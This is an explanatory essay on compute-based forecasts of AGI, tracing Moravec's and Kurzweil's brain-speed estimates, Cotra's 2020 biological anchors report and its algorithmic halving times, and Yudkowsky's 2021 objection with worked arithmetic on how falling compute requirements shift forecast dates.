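# Falling compute requirements and compute-based forecasts of AGI

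## How a compute-based forecast works, from Moravec in 1988 onward

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A compute-based forecast predicts when AGI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to create, projecting how much computation the best-funded developers will be able to buy each year, and picking the first year they can buy enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making forecasts of this kind in the 1970s and published the best-known one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide audience around 2000. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a far more detailed version, usually called the biological anchors report.

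The main objection to the method is that the amount of computation needed keeps falling as researchers find ways to get the same ability out of less. If nobody can foresee how far it will fall, good data on chips and budgets will not settle the date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised this objection to the 2020 report in 2021. How much this weakens the forecast depends on how fast and how steadily the requirement falls, and some simple arithmetic shows why.

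### Two lines that cross

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Most of the FLOP behind a modern AI system's abilities go into training. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's plain-language summary of the 2020 report, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A neural network produces an answer, receives the correct one and adjusts its internal connections, millions of times over. Bigger networks and harder tasks require more computation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

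Available compute is the training compute the best-funded project can afford in a given year. It rises when chips do more operations per dollar or when budgets grow. Required compute is the training compute needed to reach a stated ability with the methods known in a given year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lowers required compute, and the halving time is how long it takes to fall by half.

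Forecasters plot available compute and required compute on a scale where each step up is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, so steady exponential change appears as a straight line. The line for available compute slopes up, the line for required compute slopes down, and the forecast is the year in which they meet.

Suppose that required compute today is R and available compute is A. The gap between them, counted in doublings, is G = log2(R/A). If available compute doubles every d years and required compute halves every h years, then after t years hardware and spending have closed t/d doublings of the gap and better methods have closed t/h. Nothing remains of it when t/d + t/h = G, so

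wait = G / (1/d + 1/h).

In the table, available compute starts ten orders of magnitude (33.2 doublings) below the requirement and doubles every year. The table shows the wait for several halving times of the requirement. The last column shows the years saved if a single breakthrough, on top of the steady progress, cuts the requirement a thousandfold.

| Halving time of required compute | Wait | Share of the gap closed by better methods | Saved by one thousandfold breakthrough |
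|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement never falls | 33.2 years | 0% | 10.0 years |
| 30 months | 23.7 years | 29% | 7.1 years |
| 8 months | 13.3 years | 60% | 4.0 years |
| 2 months | 4.7 years | 86% | 1.4 years |

A halving time of thirty months is close to what the 2020 report assumed, and eight months is close to a later measurement for language models, so those two rows span a realistic range. The forecast dates in them differ by about ten years. A forecast that leaves out the fall in compute requirements will be roughly ten years too late in the slower case and twenty in the faster.

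Falling compute requirements have a large effect on the forecast date, but they don't decide it alone. If the requirement halves every 30 months, hardware and spending still close 71% of the gap between available and required compute. If it halves every eight months, better methods close most of the gap. The date is no harder to calculate in either case, as long as the halving time is known and steady, because halving the requirement has the same effect in the formula as doubling the supply. A predictable fall in the requirement also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors about today's requirement. A tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 years if methods don't improve, 2.4 years at a 30-month halving time and 1.3 years at eight months.

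Breakthroughs disrupt the forecast less than one might expect. In the 30-month case, a thousandfold gain brings the crossing forward to the seventeenth year, whether it comes in year 2 or year 15. If it comes in year 20, the lines cross at once, because the remaining gap is smaller than a thousandfold. A single discovery would have to provide a gain of the full ten orders of magnitude to eliminate the wait today.

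The objection is stronger against the formula's assumptions. Nobody can be sure that the halving time for AGI resembles the halving time for the tasks researchers can measure, or that it will stay the same for decades. The formula also assumes that some finite amount of compute, R, would produce AGI with today's methods. Nobody has observed R, so forecasters have to estimate it, and they first based their estimates on the brain.

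### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was writing programs to match the views from two cameras, and found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that full stereoscopic matching took hours, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. But his adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that AI lacked theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, repeats a joking version of this view, that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

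McCarthy thought that required compute would drop below available compute as soon as someone had the right ideas. If he was right, nobody could have predicted the date of AGI from a chart of hardware. Moravec thought the shortage of hardware was real and measurable.

Moravec's first estimate, written up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and gave about 10^12 operations a second. For *Mind Children* he started instead from the retina, whose circuitry neuroscientists understood best. Computer vision programs that detected edges and motion about as well as the retina does would need 10^9 operations a second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 for the whole brain, which *The Universal Robot* equated to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. A decade later he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those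 in the retina, and the estimate rose to 10^14. These changes in method raised the estimate a hundredfold in about 25 years. If computing power doubles every year, that increase delays the forecast date by between six and seven years.

These figures are in operations per second and describe the speed needed to run a mind, whereas training compute is the total number of operations needed to produce one. The distinction hardly came up in 1988 because programmers mostly wrote AI software by hand, and a long, expensive training phase was not yet standard.

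Moravec drew the rising line by plotting the historical fall in the cost of computing. He also distinguished between what computers could do and what AI researchers could get. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990. Computing power per dollar rose quickly, but AI researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations, and the two trends cancelled out. A typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second for the whole period. The power per program started to climb only after 1990, and passed 100 million instructions per second by 1997. A forecast based only on chip prices would have wrongly shown the compute available to AI researchers rising steeply during the stall.

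Moravec treated the compute requirement as a fixed value, which changed only when he revised his estimate. He estimated how much "efficient computation" it would take to do the brain's work, using programs that nobody in 1988 knew how to write, so his figure was not quite required compute in the sense defined above. With the methods of that year, the true requirement may have been far higher, or no amount of hardware may have been enough. He expected the programs to be developed as the machines improved. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware.

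Moravec's best example is computer chess. Over forty years, programs went from hopeless to world champion through what he calls a handful of good ideas, along with stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. This supports his view that hardware is important, but the good ideas were needed too, and chess is a narrow, well-defined game. His forecast also holds the compute requirement fixed at the brain's level, so it will be too early if programmers lag behind the hardware and too late if they find a method that needs less compute than the brain's.

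### Whether Moravec meant 2010 or about 2030

Yudkowsky's December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, opens with an imaginary 1988 conversation in which a character named Moravec argues that the brain runs at 10^13 operations a second, that supercomputers will reach that speed by about 2010, and that strong AI should therefore arrive around then. Readers objected that Moravec's book puts human-level machines much later. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have updated the forecast between 1988 and 1998.

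The record supports the readers. According to Moravec's 2004 account, his 1988 book predicted 10^13 operations a second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In his 1998 preface, he wrote that the same book predicted humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers "in forty years", which means 2028. Both are recollections, so by themselves they would not rule out Yudkowsky's suggestion. But when *Mind Children* came out in 1988, Kirkus Reviews quoted its opening sentence, in which Moravec says that robots with human intelligence will be common "within fifty years".

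The 2010 date resembles an earlier forecast of Moravec's. Around 1980 he predicted that multimillion-dollar computers would reach human competence within twenty years. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to buy AI researchers such a machine, so he based the forecast on computers they could afford. The disagreement is over whose computer counts as available, not over the brain estimate. A $10 million supercomputer costs a thousand times as much as a $10,000 workstation. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which would take twenty years at the two-year doubling time of the 1970s, or fifteen at the 18-month doubling time of the 1980s.

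If Moravec had meant the first supercomputer that was fast enough, his forecast would have failed. Several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did so for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, but no human-level AI followed. Moravec could fairly answer that robotics researchers had no access to those machines. His own company's self-navigating vehicles were running on about 10^9 operations a second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy. By his own dating, the forecast was not yet due in December 2026.

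The hardware half of Moravec's forecast has held up well. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the essayist Gwern (2026) calls it "remarkably accurate" and asks whether Moravec would still base his estimate on the retina today or would prefer to use training compute, data or algorithmic efficiency.

### Kurzweil's version

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's speed more directly. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, two thousand times Moravec's 1988 figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

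Kurzweil was not much troubled by the uncertainty in this number. He reckoned that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, and that the pace was increasing, so a hundredfold error would move the date by about six years. His argument is sound, and the formula gives the same result for an error in R. With yearly doubling, even the difference between the two men's estimates moves the date by only eleven years. But the argument covers errors of a few orders of magnitude in a fixed requirement, and Kurzweil did not estimate how quickly the requirement might fall.

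Kurzweil kept the compute requirement fixed at the brain's level because he expected AI to be modeled on the brain. He called brain-level hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and expected the missing software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, if need be with blood-cell-sized robots sent through its capillaries by about 2030. If AI is to be a working copy of the brain, the brain's computation is a natural estimate of what it needs. That assumption is much weaker if engineers find another design. Kurzweil himself noted that efficient simulations of brain regions, such as researcher Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing, seemed to need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons' theoretical potential. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that the software was the more controversial half of his case.

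Kurzweil's mathematics treats better algorithms as adding to the available compute rather than reducing the compute a mind requires. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, lists the fast Fourier transform, a shortcut for analysing signals, beside improvements in circuit design as something that multiplies the power of computation. This is close to what forecasters now call effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year. The method is legitimate, since raising the line for available compute is equivalent to lowering the line for required compute. But Kurzweil fitted his curve to calculations per second per $1,000 for actual machines, which better algorithms don't change, so his chart leaves out the algorithmic gains he describes. The appendix extends the projection to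 2049, when $1,000 is supposed to buy the computation of the whole human race, and keeps the requirement for a single human mind at 10^16 calculations per second throughout.

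## The 2020 biological anchors report and its halving times

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, changed Moravec's and Kurzweil's method in two ways. She estimated the compute needed to train a capable system as well as to run one, and she assumed that the training requirement falls every year as methods improve. Her draft is more than 200 pages long and comes with a spreadsheet where readers can replace her numbers with their own. Her median date for transformative AI is about 2052.

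The report forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning software with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report, said this would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years now. Software could have that effect and still be worse than people at some things, so TAI is a slightly looser target than AGI.

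Cotra estimated the cost of only one of the many ways TAI might come about, in which developers train a single large model and then run many copies of it. Her forecast gives the probability that somebody can afford that training run by a given year. TAI could arrive sooner if a collection of cheaper, specialized systems is enough, or later if developers have the computing power but lack the data.

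### From running a brain to training one

The report starts from the brain's speed, as Moravec and Kurzweil did, using an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate counts each signal as one to ten FLOP. That comes to about 10^15 FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's later figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Skeptics of such estimates suspect that nerve cells also do a lot of hidden computing. Synapses outnumber nerve cells about a thousand to one, so this computing would dominate the total only if each cell did more than a thousand times as much as each synapse.

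Cotra then adjusted for the quality of 2020's engineering. As she explained to Filan, things that people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail. She added a couple of orders of magnitude for this, then subtracted one because a transformative model doesn't need every human ability. The result was 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second.

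This adjustment matters to the dispute over falling requirements because it is where the state of AI methods first enters the calculation. The brain's speed is the same in every decade, so a forecaster who used it in 1980 without a larger penalty for that era's methods would have reached the absurd conclusion that AI research would make no progress over the next forty years.

To get from running a model to training it, the report uses a formula with three factors:

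training compute = F × H × D.

F is the FLOP per subjective second and D is the number of data points the model must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting the next word. A model learning the computer game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets feedback from a win or loss. In natural selection, a data point is an animal's whole life up to the point where it reproduces or fails to.

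D depends on the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative network would do about as much computation per parameter, or adjustable number, as existing networks do. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, this implies about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that the amount of data needed grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Extrapolating to a network this large gives about 10^13 data points.

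With a horizon of nine hours, or about 3 × 10^4 seconds, the three factors multiply to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The report's own median for that horizon is ten times higher, probably because Cotra combined whole probability distributions rather than just their midpoints. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty about H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude.

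### Six anchors and their weights

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate required compute. Cotra used six, three of which use the formula above and differ only in horizon length. Each anchor's weight is her probability that it best describes the minimum compute that would have been enough with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
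|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with brain-like speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
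| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors count the computation directly instead of using the formula. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft system. Cotra multiplied the brain's total by a thousand, mainly because machines learn from experience much less efficiently than children do. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on more text than a person could read in a hundred lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

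For evolution, she took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. About 10^21 worms each performing 10^4 FLOP per second over 10^16 seconds of evolution give 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor falls between these two. It assumes that researchers could search for a compact recipe for a learning brain, as evolution did, but with the efficiency of modern training.

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability at their low ends. If a few million dollars of computing were enough to produce TAI, she reasoned, some company would have done it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's roughly $1 million training run, and gave less weight to those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to the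 10^28 FLOP in the table.

Cotra sensibly lowered the probability of very low compute requirements because TAI did not exist in 2020, but she made no matching cut to the probability of very high ones. The rapid progress of language models was arguably evidence against very high requirements, since one might have expected systems fifteen orders of magnitude short of the long-horizon anchor to do much less.

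The combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise, and that most of her critics had attacked the weights rather than the anchors. When she weighted every anchor equally, the median moved little, although the probability of TAI within five or ten years changed a good deal. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, similarly reports that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. That anchor is near the middle, with 35% of the weight on anchors that require less compute and 35% on possibilities that require more.

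### When somebody could pay for the training run

The report estimates the supply of computation from its price and from spending on training runs. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, it assumes that the price of a given amount of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. It also assumes that spending on the largest training run rises quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

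Until either limit is reached, available compute grows by 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 0.9 doublings a year, or one doubling about every 13 months. If required compute halves every two years, the gap closes by another half a doubling a year, for a total of 1.4, and better methods account for 36% of that total. With a three-year halving time, they account for 27%. At 1.4 doublings a year, an uncertainty of 22 orders of magnitude in the 2020 requirement corresponds to about half a century of progress, even if none of the trends slows down.

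The full model gives a probability of about 8% that the training run is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050 for TAI itself. She thought a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080 was also plausible.

### How fast, and how far, the requirement falls

The report gives each anchor its own halving time and limit on the total gain from better methods after 2020. At a constant rate, an anchor reaches its limit after h × log2(M) years, where h is the halving time and M is the maximum gain. For the medium-horizon anchor, a thousandfold gain takes about ten halvings, or 20 years.

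| Anchor | Halving time | Maximum gain | Limit reached at a constant rate | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 2040 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 orders of magnitude | 2040 | 3 × 10^31 |
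| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 orders of magnitude | 2047 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 orders of magnitude | 2053 | 10^36 |

(The short-horizon medians are rounded, which is why they seem to fall by only a factor of 30.)

The anchors that require more compute have more room to improve, and mostly improve faster. This is reasonable, since a method that needs as much computation as all of evolution presumably wastes much of it. As a result, the gap between the lowest and highest medians narrows from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to ten in 2100.

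The report's curves flatten before the dates in the fourth column. They are S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so the requirement falls at a fairly steady rate at first, then increasingly slowly as it nears the limit. In 2040, the medium-horizon anchor would still not have reached its full thousandfold gain.

Over a long period, these limits have a much larger effect than the halving times. A requirement that halved every two years from 2020 to 2100 would fall by a factor of a trillion, but the medium-horizon anchor caps the reduction at a factor of a thousand. By 2100, the limit therefore removes nine orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

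A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the two interact. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 per 10^17 FLOP. If that price halves every two and a half years, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. After that, available compute doubles 0.9 times a year and meets the falling requirement in the years below. For simplicity, the calculation uses straight lines instead of S-curves and leaves out the ceiling on spending.

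| Halving time of required compute | Limit on total gain | Year the lines cross |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement never falls | none | 2054 |
| 2 years | thousandfold | 2043 |
| 16 months | thousandfold | 2043 |
| 2 years | no limit | 2042 |
| 16 months | no limit | 2039 |

The report accounts for algorithmic progress, which brings its forecast date forward by 11 years. The effect is larger if spending stops doubling. Under the report's assumptions, spending would reach 1% of US GDP in the early 2040s. Without algorithmic progress, the remaining gap would then take until the mid-2060s to close.

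The second and third rows have the same date because required compute reaches its thousandfold limit before the lines cross in both cases, in 2040 with the longer halving time and in 2033 with the shorter one. With the report's S-curves, a shorter halving time would still make the date somewhat earlier, because the slowdown begins well before the limit. But a reader who thinks methods will improve much faster than the report assumes needs to raise the limits as well as shorten the halving times. Otherwise, most of the extra progress will not affect the date.

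### The evidence behind the halving times

The main evidence came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much less computation it took to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improved. The fixed level was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. They trained six openly available networks, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched that accuracy, and counted the FLOP required.

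The best of them, EfficientNet-B0 from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, or one every 15 months or so, and a trend fitted to all six networks gave 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems. In the much older field of optimization, they reported that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of problems on the same hardware halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

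This design isolates algorithmic progress well because the task and target stay fixed while the methods change. Its weakness is that the target was seven years old by the end. The experiment shows how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability fell, but Cotra needed to know how quickly it was falling for an ability that nobody had yet achieved. Six image classifiers are also a small sample for an 80-year forecast.

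Cotra's second source was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study by Katja Grace. Grace collected records of improvement in six areas of computing, mostly outside machine learning, such as chess and the factoring of large numbers. In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra explains that she did not examine the study closely because Grace wrote most of it before the boom in deep learning (the training of large multilayered neural networks) and because its results don't translate easily into halving times for a fixed task.

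Instead, Cotra relied on how Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, interpreted Grace's results. He thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months, similar to but slightly slower than Hernandez and Brown's figure. That range is one expert's summary of six different kinds of data, so it only loosely supports any particular number within it.

Cotra then lengthened the figures to halving times of 24 to 42 months, about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as the 16-month halving time for image classifiers. Over a decade, a 16-month halving time cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 180, a two-year halving time by 32, and a three-year one by ten.

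The first of her two reasons was that large groups of researchers were working directly on narrow, well-defined benchmarks such as ImageNet. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure whether a new technique reduced the compute needed to train one. Any reduction would have to come from techniques that researchers had developed for image classifiers or language models and that happened to carry over.

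Her second reason was that a transformative model might depend on several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement. If each ability takes a share of the training compute, the one whose requirement falls most slowly eventually accounts for most of the total. For example, if two abilities each take half of the compute and the requirement falls for only one of them, the total can never fall by more than half.

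Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows how large the adjustment should be. The second is also weaker if a single general method serves every ability, because improving that method then reduces the compute needed for all of them at once. There was also an argument for shortening the halving times. People had been classifying photographs with neural networks for years and may have used up many of the easy gains, while training very large models was new and had more left to improve. Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would want shorter halving times. Later measurements for language models suggest that those readers were right.

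She also admitted that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components: the 2020 requirement, hardware prices and spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, praised her candor but complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". Her priorities were understandable, because the 2020 requirement, which took up most of the report, was uncertain by far more orders of magnitude. But the effect of an error in the halving time grows with every year of the forecast, unlike that of an error in the starting requirement.

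The model also treats each halving time as a single known number. Its wide range of dates comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the starting requirement. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized the use of single numbers and concluded that the model was overconfident. If the halving times had also been distributions, the forecast would have given more probability to both early and late dates, and a sensitivity test could have shown how much the forecast depended on them.

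### What counts as a 2020 method, and where breakthroughs fit

The requirement for a given year is the compute it would take to train a transformative model if researchers began with that year's architectures and algorithms and had about two to five years to work on the problem. The "2020 requirement" therefore allows for software developed after 2020. The definition ignores whether anyone could afford the compute. Cotra estimated a 90% chance that the 2020 requirement was at or below the evolution anchor, which is almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than she thought anyone could reasonably afford in 2020.

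The 2020 figure already accounts for inventions that good researchers could have made within a few years of trying, so the halving times cover only the progress beyond that. The figure is hard to check, even in hindsight, because it concerns what researchers could have built with computers that nobody had.

The definition also affected the weights. For the lifetime anchor to be right with a brain-sized model, researchers would have had to beat existing trends in data efficiency by a huge margin within two to five years. The genome anchor, taken literally, would have required them to design a network that does millions of operations per parameter in each step, when existing designs did between one and a hundred. Cotra thought both unlikely in so short a time and gave the two anchors a combined weight of 15%. Both would have been much more plausible over twenty years.

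Cotra distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs. In her terms, a breakthrough takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". A halving time can't represent such a change, because there is no finite requirement to halve before the breakthrough.

The 10% of probability beyond the evolution anchor covers the cases where such a breakthrough would be most needed. Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in those cases, which she called a somewhat conservative choice, so the model's probability of TAI by 2100 cannot exceed 90%, however fast hardware improves. She accounted for other unforeseen discoveries outside the model. Epoch AI explains that she expected the model's probabilities to be too high for early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers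 would probably have found a different path to TAI by then.

The report keeps the weights on its six anchors fixed from 2020 to 2100, which leaves out a kind of progress it describes. Researchers might learn to train models for long tasks without waiting long for feedback, for example by breaking the tasks into parts, having people rate the intermediate steps, or relying on skills the model learned from shorter tasks. Cotra thought such techniques were more likely to bring the horizon down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would shift weight toward the shorter horizons over time.

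That shift could lower the compute requirement by more than all the algorithmic progress the model allows. Moving from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon one reduces the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 10^31 FLOP, a factor of 3,000. For the medium-horizon anchor, the model limits gains from better methods to a factor of 1,000 over the whole century.

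## Yudkowsky's objection of 2021 and the replies

Cotra's model already allowed for better methods, but Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the whole model should be thrown out. He said that nobody knows how much compute AGI would take at any level of knowledge, including today's, and that this amount can't be worked out from a halving time alone.

The essay is a series of invented conversations. A character named "OpenPhil" defends the 2020 report, but Yudkowsky wrote that character's lines, so they show only what he expected his opponents to say. At one point his own character asks how the model fits the history of computing, and OpenPhil's reply is a placeholder because Yudkowsky couldn't guess what Open Philanthropy would answer. The real replies came within weeks, and the best of them differ from the ones he wrote.

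### The argument as a list of premises

Yudkowsky never sets the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can graph the growth of hardware. They can't graph the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much hardware each level of knowledge would require.
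3. Knowledge accumulates, so the hardware requirement falls over time, by an amount nobody can work out in advance.
4. Developers look for the cheapest and quickest route, so they will probably reach AGI by a method that the forecasters haven't thought of and that uses computation differently.
5. Brains and evolution also use computation differently from any AI that people will build, so biology doesn't reveal the requirement either.
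6. A forecaster who is missing any one of these inputs can't calculate the date.

Yudkowsky concludes that AGI will predictably arrive eventually, because hardware is improving while the compute AGI requires is falling, but that nobody can say when.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Someone who guessed that the minimum is now 200, and that the cleverest people alive score 190, would expect one of them to be able to destroy the world in fifteen years. Even if the rate of decline were known exactly, this forecast would be worthless because the starting gap depends on the guess of 200, and averaging several such guesses wouldn't help. The same problem would affect Cotra's report even if her halving times were exactly right.

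The premise that compute requirements fall is well supported for a claim about future inventions. Yudkowsky recalls an estimate from around 2006 that AGI would take about 10^43 operations, the total performed by all animal brains during evolution. He thought it absurdly high at the time, although he had not foreseen that researchers would come to rely on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors. Rerunning evolution was attractive only because it required no understanding of how to design a mind, so almost any understanding would lead to a method needing less compute. In such cases, one can predict that requirements will fall without predicting which invention will lower them.

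Yudkowsky's case against basing forecasts on biology starts from how neurons work. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them one after another, but a slow parallel machine generally can't imitate a long sequence of steps. Yudkowsky infers that a skilled designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. One commenter disputed that figure at length, and another pointed out that it hardly matters because energy efficiency is different from computational efficiency.

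Yudkowsky also compares computation with electric power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That idea is obviously absurd to people because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing computation would seem just as absurd if people knew how brains and future AIs use it.

The history of AI gives some support to the premise about new methods. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 separate models, because researchers had no standard way to turn much more compute into much better results until deep learning provided one. Forecasters now need to estimate the total compute used to train a network, rather than the speed of a running program, as in Moravec's 1988 forecast. The large amount of compute used in training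 doesn't contradict the premise that requirements only fall, because Moravec's figure was never an estimate of what 1988 methods would require.

### Too slow, unknowable, or about the wrong method

Readers of the essay often confuse three complaints about the halving time: that it is too long, that nobody can know it, and that it describes the same method needing less compute, whereas AGI will come from a different method. A compute-based model can address some of these complaints better than the essay suggests.

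Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's halving time was too long. He calculated that it implied researchers with 2006 methods could match the systems of 2021 by using about 50 times more compute, which he did not believe. If the halving time is the only problem, the model's user can enter a shorter one and raise the limits on total progress rather than abandon the model. But only a much shorter halving time would change the forecast a lot. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, the lines cross in 2042 if the requirement halves every two years without limit. For them to cross in 2030, it would have to halve about every five and a half months from 2020 onward.

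A probability distribution can partly answer the complaint that nobody knows the rate, which a single halving time can't do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that ordinary progress is slower than a halving every two and a half years. He thought that occasional breakthroughs make the average rate faster but also make it hard to predict.

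A forecaster could know the long-run average rate of progress exactly and still miss the date of AGI by a decade, as an invented example shows. Suppose that available compute starts ten orders of magnitude short of the requirement and doubles every year, while routine progress halves the requirement every four years. Breakthroughs arrive at random, once a decade on average, and each cuts the requirement by a factor of 100. On average, routine progress and breakthroughs together halve the requirement every 13 months, and the formula gives a wait of 17 years. The actual wait depends on how many breakthroughs arrive before available compute meets the requirement. It is 27 years with none, 21 with one, 16 with two and 11 with three. There is about a 7% chance of waiting the full 27 years and a 9% chance of waiting 11 or less.

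A forecaster who knows nothing about how fast the compute requirement falls can still put an upper limit on the wait. If knowledge only accumulates, as Yudkowsky assumes, the requirement can't rise, so the wait in this example can't exceed the 33 years it would take if the requirement never fell. But that limit depends on knowing the starting gap of ten orders of magnitude, and he denies that anyone does. His argument about ignorance is much stronger against the starting requirement than against the halving time.

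In his remaining complaint, Yudkowsky predicted that developers would take "an algorithmically different approach" that used computing power in some other way, rather than train the brain-sized networks Cotra described with less compute. His OpenPhil character asks whether the halving time shouldn't simply include such a change.

In principle it can. Required compute in year t is the cost of the cheapest method known in that year:

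R(t) = the minimum of C(m) over every method m known in year t,

where C(m) is the compute that method m needs to produce AGI. A new invention adds a method to the list. The minimum then falls or stays where it was, and it makes no difference to the definition whether the new method resembles the old ones. A switch to a completely different approach is a sudden drop in R.

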